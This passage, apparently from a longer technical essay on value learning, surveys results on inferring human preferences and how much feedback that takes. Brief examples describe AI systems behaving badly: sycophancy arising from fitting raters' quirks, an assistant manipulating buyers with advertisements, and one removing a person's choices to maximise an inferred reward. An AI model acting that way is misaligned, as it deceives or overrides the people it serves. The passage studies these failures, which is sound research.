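Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that any reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally, because a reasonable account is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining that agreement would come close to solving the whole problem. Their evidence is that these judgements are intricate and vary. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed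 what they would pay for goods, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

This evidence shows how complicated it is to *describe* human rationality in human terms. The shortest program for Nora's behaviour could still work by combining goals with a way of pursuing them, if that is roughly what her brain does. A reasonable pair would then be almost as short as any other. But the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair would still be nearly as short, because the proofs about them don't use the conjecture. Simplicity therefore doesn't exclude useless explanations even if the conjecture is false, and it favours them if the conjecture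 is true.

### Asking people

Asking Nora what she wants adds no information if the learner already knows how she would answer every question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had covered this case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would reply to any question. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this problem "easy" only because he has removed every practical obstacle, and he considered it wide open.

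A person's replies need interpreting, just like the rest of her behaviour. If she says "I'd rather have fruit", she may prefer fruit, or she may prefer cake and want to sound sensible. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive of observations, but different actions are right in each. Any procedure that relies on the archive has the same chance of choosing a given action in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however large the archive grows. The paper lists several ways to avoid this problem, including direct and *reliable* declarations of preference. To treat declarations as reliable, the learner has to assume that people usually answer sincerely and know what they prefer.

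Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*. They concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem applies to people too, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. The result therefore doesn't rule out success in practice, as long as the designer supplies such assumptions. Assuming that people answer sincerely is much weaker than assuming that they are perfectly rational, and most people would accept it for a question about dessert. It is less safe where answers change with the wording or order of the questions.

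The process that produces a choice might also provide evidence about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, facing an opponent who bets with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she calls when they are good or when they are bad. But this would require a variable named "chance of winning" to mean what its name suggests, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

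### Learning the biases from data

Christiano gave a reason to doubt that ordinary training would be enough for a neural network to learn the human biases that designers can't list. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes along with everything else. To do better than she does, a system must identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Accurate prediction alone doesn't identify them, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

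Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the idea with simulated people. Each person moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed, or subject to *hyperbolic discounting*, which means giving disproportionate weight to rewards that are close in time. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but choose the $100 when day 30 arrives. Two of the simulated people discounted hyperbolically, one who foresaw her own change of mind and one who didn't. Each of the six people also had a version that made Boltzmann-style slips, for a total of 12.

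The learner used one neural network as the planner for all the grids, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed account, so Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the person's true rewards in 7,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, it was given no rewards, but its planner was first trained to imitate perfect planning and then adapted to the person's behaviour. For comparison, they also trained planners on perfect or Boltzmann-rational behaviour and left them fixed. They scored each learner by planning perfectly with its inferred rewards and measuring what fraction of the maximum possible true reward this earned.

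| How the learner modelled the person | Share of possible reward, average over the 12 people |
|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, true rewards known for most grids | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. When the person was a perfect planner, the network without extra assumptions predicted 72% of her moves correctly after the walls had moved, against 64% for the network that started from perfect planning. Yet acting on the first network's inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the possible reward, against 88.5% for the second network's. As Christiano had warned, the network that predicted her moves better had learned nothing useful about what she wanted.

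Learning the biases thus worked better than assuming the wrong model, but the neural network was a poor planner. When it was replaced with an exact planning calculation, the score for the perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation, which assumes no biases, also beat both learned versions for every biased person who didn't make random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their figures only partly support this, because the exact calculation scored only 9% with two of the people who did slip and averaged 72% over all 12.

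In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that success in these grids depended mostly on finding the single most rewarding square, a much simpler task than understanding a person. He was surprised that knowing the true rewards in most grids helped so little. An experimenter would rarely know the true rewards for real people, though Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected reward. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the idea of one planner for all tasks. By the time of the interview, Shah had moved away from the approach. He expected a useful AI system to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking and checking its plans with them, and only in small part by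 inferring goals from their actions.

### Modelling a particular limitation

A designer can also choose one well-documented bias and build it into the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and Evans and Goodman had taken a similar approach the year before. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work uses Bayesian inference to estimate preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. It also shows that the Boltzmann model fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the model treats errors as independent and so the learner concludes that the person likes the result.

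Suppose Nora walks home the long way to avoid passing a bakery. A learner that assumes she is rational has to infer that she enjoys the walk or dislikes the street. If the learner allows for temptation she can foresee, the detour is good evidence that she would rather not eat cake. The learner can infer this because its designer has already classified giving in at the bakery as a bias, not a preference.

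*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again, so the learner can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out how to get what she wants, so her early choices are worse than her later ones. It proves guarantees for several methods of learning her preferences, assuming either that her average regret vanishes over time or that her behaviour approaches the Boltzmann-rational policy, and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

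An error can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals her preference if the learner knows she is over-optimistic.

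Economists also have to assume some things about a person in order to infer others. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone can't reveal a person's patience, rewards and beliefs together. If the analyst can take the rewards as given, for instance because a player who is serving wants to win the game, inferring the player's beliefs becomes easier. Shah and colleagues did the same when they learned the planner from grids with known rewards.

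### Choosing between menus

Temptation is the case in which a model of a bias has produced the most complete recovery result. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, starts from a model that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. A dieter first chooses a restaurant and then orders from its menu. At home she can think calmly, but at the table the smell of cake affects her. Each item x has a value on reflection, c(x), and a pull of temptation, t(x). At the table she orders the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). At home she values a menu A at

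$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[c(x) + t(x)] \;-\; \max_{x \in A}\, t(x)$$

so a menu loses value if it contains something tempting, even if she would manage to resist it. Here are two people who always order cake when they can:

| | Prefers fruit on reflection | Prefers cake on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Value on reflection (fruit, cake) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Pull of temptation (fruit, cake) | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
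| Sum, which decides the order | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Value of a menu with fruit only | 2 | 0 |
| Value of a menu with cake only | 0 | 2 |
| Value of a menu with both | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Nobody could tell them apart from any record of their orders. Milli proves that for any set of orders from any menus, there is another person who would have ordered the same things but whose reflective ranking of the items is exactly the opposite. The reversed reward therefore fits the behaviour even in a model where the human has an ordinary weakness rather than a perverse planner.

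Questions about menus distinguish the two people. The one who prefers fruit would choose a restaurant that serves only fruit over one that serves both desserts, while the other would choose the one that serves both. Milli shows that two such questions about a pair of items reveal which one the person would order and which one tempts her more. A menu's value depends only on the item she would order from it and the most tempting item on it, so the more than a million menus that can be made from twenty dishes have at most 210 different values. With n items, the number of questions needed to recover her whole ranking of menus grows in proportion to n² log n, or to n log n if a close approximation is enough.

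The result is theoretical. It requires someone who correctly foresees her own temptation and makes no mistakes when she compares menus, whom Milli calls *sophisticated*. It also requires the normative assumption that her choices at home express what she wants better than her choices at the table. Many dieters would agree, but someone who thinks that people plan too austerely and enjoy life more in the moment could do the same calculation and draw the opposite conclusion.

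### When the model of choice is wrong

Any model of human choice that a designer writes down will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate expect this to remain true outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask how much error in the model the inference can tolerate, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this tolerance in the standard models. Designers could use a slightly wrong model if it always gave a slightly wrong reward function, but if a slight error could make the reward function badly wrong, advances in psychology might never make the model accurate enough.

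In the simplest cases, a learner that ignores a small bias makes only a small error about what the human prefers. Suppose a student decides each evening whether to work on her thesis or watch a series. Compared with the series, working is worth −3 to her that evening and 5 later, so on reflection it is worth 2 more. But in the moment she counts future benefits at half their value, so working seems to be worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. If her choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she works on 38% of evenings. A learner that assumes she doesn't have this bias infers −0.5 from the 38% and concludes that she would rather not work. Observing more evenings makes it more confident in this conclusion, and an assistant that acted on it would help her avoid her thesis. If she counted future benefits at 90%, the learner would infer 1.5 instead of 2, which is close enough for most purposes. The inferred value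 falls steadily as the bias grows, and it becomes negative once she counts future benefits at less than 60%.

In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, by contrast, wrongly assuming that the person planned perfectly was nearly harmless for one kind of error and disastrous for another. A learner with this fixed assumption scored 87% when it was true and 86% when the person was a naive hyperbolic discounter, but 8.5% when she planned well and chose her actions with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and Abate cite further examples. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a learner that is wrong about which options a person had can go catastrophically wrong, as when it sees a traveller eat a dry sandwich and doesn't know that everything else was shut. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the model improved.

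Assuming the wrong bias can mislead an AI system about someone's preferences as badly as assuming no bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. An AI system that assumed she was rational would infer that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. If it instead assumed she was a hyperbolic discounter, it might infer that she simply enjoys writing through the night, and they joke that it might then delete her draft to give her the pleasure of writing it again. The likely explanation is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take.

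If a learner wrongly assumes that a person is rational, more data about other parts of her life won't necessarily correct its errors about her preferences. Shah told Filan that a learner might see a person eat cake and conclude that she doesn't care about living long. Filan objected that the learner would also see her fasten her seat belt. Shah replied that a learner that assumes she is rational could explain both by concluding that she minds dying in a violent accident but not dying of whatever cake causes. Such a learner can always add another distinction to the reward function instead of dropping the assumption that she is rational.

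Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. An assistant can also create evidence that misleads it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they love the products. In their notation, the same purchases fit both a buyer who acts rationally on a reward function that favours the product once they have seen the advertisement and a buyer whose wishes the advertisement overrode.

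Even a correct inference can cause trouble if the assistant's only aim is to maximise the inferred reward. If Nora really prefers fruit and her weakness for cake is a mistake, the assistant increases that reward by taking the choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their formalism implies this, and note that it doesn't yet account for self-determination.

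## Theorems on how fast feedback narrows down a reward function

Even when unlimited data would identify a reward function, people give only a limited number of answers. Suppose Tomas is looking for a flat, and an assistant shows him two at a time and asks which he prefers. How he feels about rent is already known, but the assistant has to learn how much he cares about ten other features, such as light, quiet and distance from work. The weight he gives each feature is between 0 and 1, and the assistant has to learn it to one part in a hundred. That makes 100 possible values for each weight, and 100¹⁰ possible reward functions. If these are all equally likely, their entropy is log₂(100¹⁰), or about 66 bits.

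### At most one bit per comparison

An answer reveals as much about the reward function as the reward function reveals about the answer, so the formula for mutual information also works the other way round:

$$I(R; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer before it asks, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew Tomas's weights exactly. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so no comparison can yield more than that. A comparison yields the full bit only if the assistant thinks both answers are equally likely and Tomas never makes a mistake.

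Now suppose he picks the flat he really prefers with probability p, whichever two flats he sees. Even someone who knew his weights would then be unsure of his answer, by

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so the most a comparison can yield is 1 − H(p). If he is right 75% of the time, H(p) is 0.81 and each answer is worth at most 0.19 bits.

Each further answer adds at most this amount, even if the assistant chooses every question in light of the earlier answers. The assistant therefore needs at least 67 perfect answers, or 353 answers that are right 75% of the time, to collect 66.4 bits.

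| Answers that are right | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for Tomas's ten weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 94 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 126 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 353 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 2,288 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | about 9,200 |

When p is close to 50%, the yield is roughly 2.9 × (p − ½)², so halving someone's advantage over a coin toss quadruples the number of answers needed. Accepting an occasional wrong result saves few answers. *Fano's inequality*, which relates the remaining uncertainty to the chance of picking the wrong candidate, implies that an assistant allowed to be wrong one time in twenty still needs at least 333 answers that are each 75% likely to be correct.

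### Why 353 answers are not enough

The count of 353 assumes that every question divides the remaining candidates into two equally likely halves. But the assistant can only ask about flats that exist, and after a few dozen answers it can predict what Tomas will say about most pairs picked at random, so it learns very little from asking about them.

The count also assumes that Tomas makes mistakes at the same rate however similar the flats are. In the Bradley-Terry model, his error rate rises towards 50% as the two flats get closer in value, and the assistant needs these close calls to measure a weight precisely. *Fisher information* captures this effect. It is the average curvature of the logarithm of the likelihood, and it is high when a small change in a weight would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers. If β = 1 and two flats differ by x in a feature whose weight is unknown,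 one answer has Fisher information

$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

about that weight, where p is the probability that Tomas picks the first flat. With n such answers, no unbiased estimate of the weight can have a variance below 1/(n𝓘), a limit known as the Cramér-Rao bound.

Suppose one flat is perfectly quiet and the other very noisy, so x = 1, and the assistant has chosen the rents so that Tomas finds the two flats about equally good. Each answer then provides 0.25 units of information, and the standard error of the weight on quiet is at best 2/√n. Getting it down to 0.01 takes 40,000 answers. If each pair differs in only one feature besides rent, estimating all ten weights this precisely takes 400,000 answers. If each pair differs in all ten features, and the rents still make the flats about equally good, every answer helps to estimate every weight, and 40,000 could be enough for all of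 them. A person ten times as consistent (β = 10) would provide 100 times as much information per answer.

The gap between 353 and 40,000 exists because the number of answers needed grows with precision at different rates under the two error models. With a fixed error rate, each extra decimal place adds the same number of answers, whereas with Bradley-Terry errors it multiplies the total by 100.

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives an example that needs relatively few questions. A doctor compares diagnostic programs that strike different balances between missed diseases and false alarms. A binary search finds her preferred balance to within ε, using a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε) rather than the 1/ε² a general method would need. According to the slides, this also works when her answers are noisy, but that would require her error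 rate to stay clearly below 50% even when the two programs were almost indistinguishable.

In either of the designs above, the assistant's error in predicting how much better one flat is than another is about 2√(d/n) for pairs like those it has asked about, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. With ten weights and 1,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.2. Scaling with √(d/n) is usual for learning from comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and if the number of weights doubles, keeping the same error takes twice as many.

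The errors in all the weights together can be larger. When each pair differs in one feature, these errors form a vector of length 2d/√n. A theorem from Stanford gives the same growth, d/√n, for an active version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here d is the number of features in the model's last layer, because the theorem assumes that the model's choices depend on those features in a simple way. The guarantee would be useless if d were the number of parameters in the whole network, which runs to billions.

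### Choosing which pairs to compare

A comparison only gives information about the features in which the two options differ, and Alice's flight bookings showed how little a learner can find out when two features always occur together. With several weights, Fisher information is a matrix, and each comparison adds p(1 − p) times xxᵀ, where x is now the list of all the feature differences. *Optimal design*, a branch of statistics, chooses the questions that make this matrix as large as possible. There are several ways to define "large":

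- *D-optimal* designs shrink the volume of the region where the weights could plausibly lie.
- *A-optimal* designs minimise the average variance of the weights.
- *E-optimal* designs improve the combination of weights that the learner knows least well.

Under the D-optimal criterion, the value of a question is log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where v is the assistant's current variance for the difference in reward between the two options. Suppose the assistant starts with a variance of 1 for both light and quiet and asks only even questions (p = 1/2). The first question about light is worth log(1.25), or 0.22. After 12 questions about light, the variance for light has fallen to 0.25 and another question about it is worth 0.06, while the first question about quiet is still worth 0.22. The criterion therefore spreads questions over different features without a separate rule.

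*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, includes an example of how much the choice of questions can matter. In a version with flats, the assistant has 1,000 possible questions, of which 999 show the same two flats and one includes the only flat with a garden. Here the person scores each flat. If the assistant picks questions at random, it asks about the garden on average once in 1,000 questions. With L possible questions, the guarantee for the squared error is of order dL/n under random choice and d²/n under the optimal design. Here d is 3, so the guarantees are 3,000/n and 9/n, leaving out constants and logarithms.

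Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, for a reward function with d features, the optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, repeated in the right proportions. For ten features that is 55, even if the assistant has millions to choose from. The design that shrinks the volume of the uncertainty region fastest also minimises the largest prediction error over all the questions. This extends a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from single items to lists. The assistant can work out the whole design before anyone answers a question.

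They also bound the probability that the learner will put two items in the wrong order. The bound falls exponentially with n, and it falls faster when the gap between the two items' rewards is larger. With ten features, it guarantees an error rate below 1% after about 850 rounds if the gap is 0.5, but only after about 21,000 if the gap is 0.1. An assistant that only needs to rank flats with clearly different rewards can therefore stop collecting feedback long before it knows the weights precisely.

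#### Lopsided pairs

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when Tomas is equally likely to pick either flat. Educational testing uses the same formula, because an exam question reveals most about a student who has an even chance of getting it right. When the answer is nearly certain, the information almost vanishes:

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better flat | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one even comparison |
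|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

The last column compares pairs with the same feature differences. If Tomas turns down a damp basement for a sunny flat, the assistant learns that he prefers the flat, but he would have made the same choice if his preference were half as strong. Mukherjee and colleagues leave out the factor p(1 − p) when they design ranking questions. Since they assume that rewards within a question differ by at most 2, they lose at most a factor of 2.4 by leaving it out.

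The best question is not always the one closest to 50%, since a choice between two identical flats splits evenly and reveals nothing. Suppose Tomas's weight on some feature is 1 and the assistant can't use rent to balance the choice. A larger difference x in that feature raises x² but lowers p(1 − p), where p is the probability that he picks the better flat. Their product, which measures the information in his answer, is highest at x = 2.4, where he picks the better flat 92% of the time.

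Early on, when the assistant knows little, mutual information is a better guide to choosing questions than Fisher information computed at a single guess about the weights. Suppose one flat is better than the other by 4, but the assistant doesn't know which. It can't predict Tomas's answer, but he will almost certainly pick the better flat, so the question yields 0.87 bits. If the assistant already knows that the two flats are equally good, it still can't predict his answer, but the question yields no information. Stanford's slides recommend questions where the model is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

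### Are comparisons worth less than scores?

For some purposes, the assistant can learn as fast from Tomas's choices as it would if he could state the reward of a flat, give or take some random error, at least in how its losses grow over time. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves this for a learner that shows a person two options in every round and aims to show good ones. The learner's loss in a round, called its regret, is the reward of the best option minus the average reward of the two it showed. The paper's method, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them.

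For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, regret after T rounds is at most of order d√T, plus a term that grows only through logarithmic factors. No method can improve on d√T in general. The guarantee is of the same order as for a learner that observes noisy rewards directly, because an improving learner shows pairs in which both options are close to the best. Their rewards are then almost equal, so p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of 0.25. By looking for good flats, the learner also stops asking about pairs in which one flat is much better than the other.

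Earlier methods had guarantees of order κd√T, where κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most lopsided pair possible. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000. Ben Yahmed and colleagues move κ into the term that stops growing, which for weighted sums is of order κd³. With ten features and κ = 22,000, that term is still 22 million, and d√T doesn't exceed it until T reaches about 5 trillion. If rewards range only from −1 to 1, d√T exceeds it after about 900,000 rounds. These figures are rough because they leave out the guarantee's constants, and the method may do much better than its worst case. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, it did better than most of the competing methods and about as well as one other.

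The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, that the true reward function is bounded and belongs to a class the learner knows, and that the learner picks the pairs. It also concerns regret rather than the reward function as a whole. An assistant that finds Tomas a flat he loves can have low regret without ever learning how much he dislikes basements.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim that scores are far more efficient than comparisons for ranking K candidate answers to each of many problems. They argue that each problem takes on the order of K² log K comparisons but only K scores, which is about 24 times as many comparisons as scores for K = 8. That many comparisons can't be necessary in general, because eight candidates make only 28 pairs. One error-free answer about each pair gives the full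 ranking, and a good sorting procedure needs at most 16 comparisons. The higher figure is plausible if the learner draws pairs at random and keeps drawing repeats, or if answers are noisy.

Measuring feedback by the number of samples also favours scores, because a score with 100 possible values can carry up to 6.6 bits, while a comparison can carry only one. Mohsin and colleagues took their scores from a language model acting as judge, and people may not be able to give such fine-grained scores reliably.

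### Rates for demonstrations

A demonstration contains many choices, so it can carry far more bits than a comparison, but the error falls with the number of demonstrations much as it does with the number of comparisons. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. The squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of complete demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL measured error by how well the learned reward explained the expert's behaviour, and their bounds fell only as 1/√n. The new bound on that error falls as 1/n, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred.

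The paper also proves that no method can beat the d/n rate when the expert fits the model and the environment has no randomness, so the rate is essentially settled in this case. In random environments the guarantee can be weaker, and the paper leaves open whether a practical algorithm can achieve the best possible rate there.

The proof requires that the weights are identifiable, and it measures errors by their effect on behaviour. If some combination of weights barely affects what the expert does, the learner can still be badly wrong about it after many demonstrations. Such an error is harmless for imitation but could matter when an assistant uses the learned reward in a new setting.

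Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the guarantee still holds if the expert doesn't fit the model. The learner converges just as quickly, but to the weights that best explain the demonstrations under the wrong model.

Without a list of features, learning is much slower. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the long-run value of each action changes smoothly with the state. If the state has d dimensions and s measures the smoothness, the squared error falls as

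$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

apart from logarithms, where n is now the number of observed actions. With s = 2, which roughly means that the slope of the function also changes gradually, the cost of a tenfold reduction in squared error rises steeply with the number of dimensions:

| What the learner assumes about the reward | Data needed for a tenfold smaller squared error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of known features | 10 times as much |
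| Smooth, 2 dimensions | 32 times |
| Smooth, 10 dimensions | about 3,200 times |
| Smooth, 20 dimensions | 1,000,000 times |

Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no algorithm can improve on it without stronger assumptions. Their data also come from one long record of behaviour, in which neighbouring observations resemble each other. If the expert's situation takes 50 steps to become roughly independent of where it started, a record of 50,000 steps gives about as much information as 1,000 independent observations.

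The learner converges to the reward function with the smallest average square among all those that differ only by potential shaping. The rate describes how quickly it reaches this function, which is chosen by convention and need not be the expert's true reward function.

### Demonstrating only after a surprise

All these rates apply when the person supplies n answers or demonstrations before the system acts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh let the system act from the start. It faces a series of tasks, each with its own reward that the system knows, such as a reward for reaching an address quickly. The person also has preferences that apply in every task, such as not frightening pedestrians, which the system has to learn. If the system does more than ε worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and demonstrates what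 to do. Otherwise the system learns nothing from the task. Amin, Jiang and Singh bound the total number of surprises.

If the system can design the tasks, the bound is of order log(1/ε), however many states there are. The system builds an environment in which the person can either stay in any given state or leave for a fixed reference state. It sets the known reward of each state so that staying and leaving are equally good according to its current guess. The person's choice in a state shows whether the guess for that state was too high or too low, which halves the range of possible values. One demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, so all the ranges halve at once. About seven demonstrations are therefore enough to know ten unknown values to within 0.01. This agrees with the count in bits, since each demonstration gives ten yes-or-no answers and the ten values need about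 66 bits.

An adversary who picks the tasks can make the preferences much harder to learn. For preferences with d parameters, Amin, Jiang and Singh give a method that limits the number of surprises to the order of d² log(d/ε). The system keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains all the preferences still consistent with the demonstrations. It acts on the preferences at the centre. A surprise shows that the person's behaviour is better than the system's under the true preferences, although not under those at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the system draws the smallest new one around the other half. The new ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one's, which for ten parameters is a guaranteed reduction of only 4.4%. The d² in the bound comes from these slow reductions.

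They also prove that an adversary can surprise any method at least on the order of d log(1/ε) times. With ten parameters and ε = 0.01, the upper bound is about 690 surprises and the lower bound about 46, ignoring constant factors.

The adversary can also choose easy tasks forever, in which case the system never learns the person's preferences but never surprises the person either. So a bound on surprises guarantees good behaviour, but not that the system ever identifies the reward function. The bound counts mild and disastrous surprises equally, though, and a person can't correct a system after an irreversible mistake.

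The person also has to notice every bad decision and demonstrate without error. A single mistaken demonstration could make the system discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains the true preferences, and the method cannot recover it.

### The rater as a channel of limited capacity

In all the theorems so far, more answers bring the learner closer to the reward function. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) argues that more answers stop helping beyond a certain point. It is a theoretical preprint by an independent researcher, who is not the Cao of the identifiability theorems. It treats a rater as a two-stage communication channel, in which what the person truly wants, U, becomes an internal judgement, H, which becomes the observable feedback, Y. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, and the smaller of the two limits is the capacity C.

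For the lower bound, Cao imagines M possible targets that are far enough apart for no single action to suit two of them. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and any action that doesn't suit the true target costs at least ε + Δ. If all M targets are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

$$\text{expected loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For Tomas's 100¹⁰ candidates, let a right guess cost 0 and a wrong one 1. With a perfect comparison worth 1 bit, the expected loss is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/66.4, or 97%.

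The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. Cao concludes that, for a fixed capacity and a fixed number of targets, more samples alone can't reduce the loss. But the learner in this theorem sees only one piece of feedback about the target before it acts. When the paper considers a dataset of m labels, it draws a new target for each label, so the total information can reach m times C but is spread over m targets.

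The conclusion doesn't hold when many answers concern one unchanging target. If Tomas's weights stay the same and his errors are independent, n answers can carry up to n times C, and C in the formula becomes nC:

$$\text{expected loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{nC + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

This bound reaches zero after 66 perfect answers, or 347 answers that are right 75% of the time. These counts match those at the start of the section, apart from the slack in Fano's inequality. In this case, more labels do overcome the barrier, and the theorems on comparisons and demonstrations describe how quickly.

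The bound does apply to a service that has to act for each new user after a single click. The service can learn from a million clicks by other people what users usually want and how their clicks relate to their wishes, but it still has only one click from the new user. Cao also derives the capacity that a given level of performance requires. The assistant would need about 59 bits from a single message to guess right 90% of the time among Tomas's candidates, which is more than a click can carry, though a few sentences might carry enough.

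Cao suggests that once training has used up the real signal, further optimisation fits the raters' quirks, and that this could help explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper has no experiments testing this.

There is also a way for a limit like Cao's to survive any number of labels about a single target, but it requires a different assumption from the one in the paper. Cao assumes that the person forms a new, independent judgement for each sample. Suppose instead that Tomas forms one simplified picture of what he wants and answers every question from it. His answers together can then reveal no more about his true wishes than the picture contains:

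$$I(U; Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \le I(U; H) \quad \text{for every } n$$

If he has never thought about what damp would do to his asthma, his choices between flats can't reveal how much he should care about damp, however many he compares. More answers would average out his accidental mistakes and give the assistant a more accurate estimate of his current view, which still doesn't take damp into account.

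## Using human data to steer a system instead of inferring a fixed reward

In most of the theorems so far, a person's answers are evidence about a reward function that stays the same while the learner collects those answers. Tomas's choices between flats couldn't show how much he should care about damp. But if he moves into a damp flat and starts coughing, he will complain, and a system that is still collecting feedback can use the complaint.

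Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep machines on course, gives a general reason to keep collecting human feedback. A ship that crosses 3,000 km of ocean on a plan computed in port will end up 52 km from the harbour if its heading is off by one degree. Unpredicted winds and currents add further errors. If the ship instead checks its position every 100 km and aims at the harbour again, the same compass error leaves it less than 2 km off. Engineers can prove that some controllers with sensors will reach their goal safely despite any disturbance up to a certain size. In most environments, no plan without sensors has that guarantee.

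An AI system can use human data as a ship uses a sensor, to correct its course along the way. A system that infers a reward function once and maximises it forever is more like a ship following a fixed plan made in port. Its reward function has to be right about every situation it will ever meet, including those that no human has considered. What people want will change with their circumstances and technologies. Nobody has to approve every step, but information about people's wishes in new circumstances has to reach the system somehow.

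### Ambitious and narrow value learning

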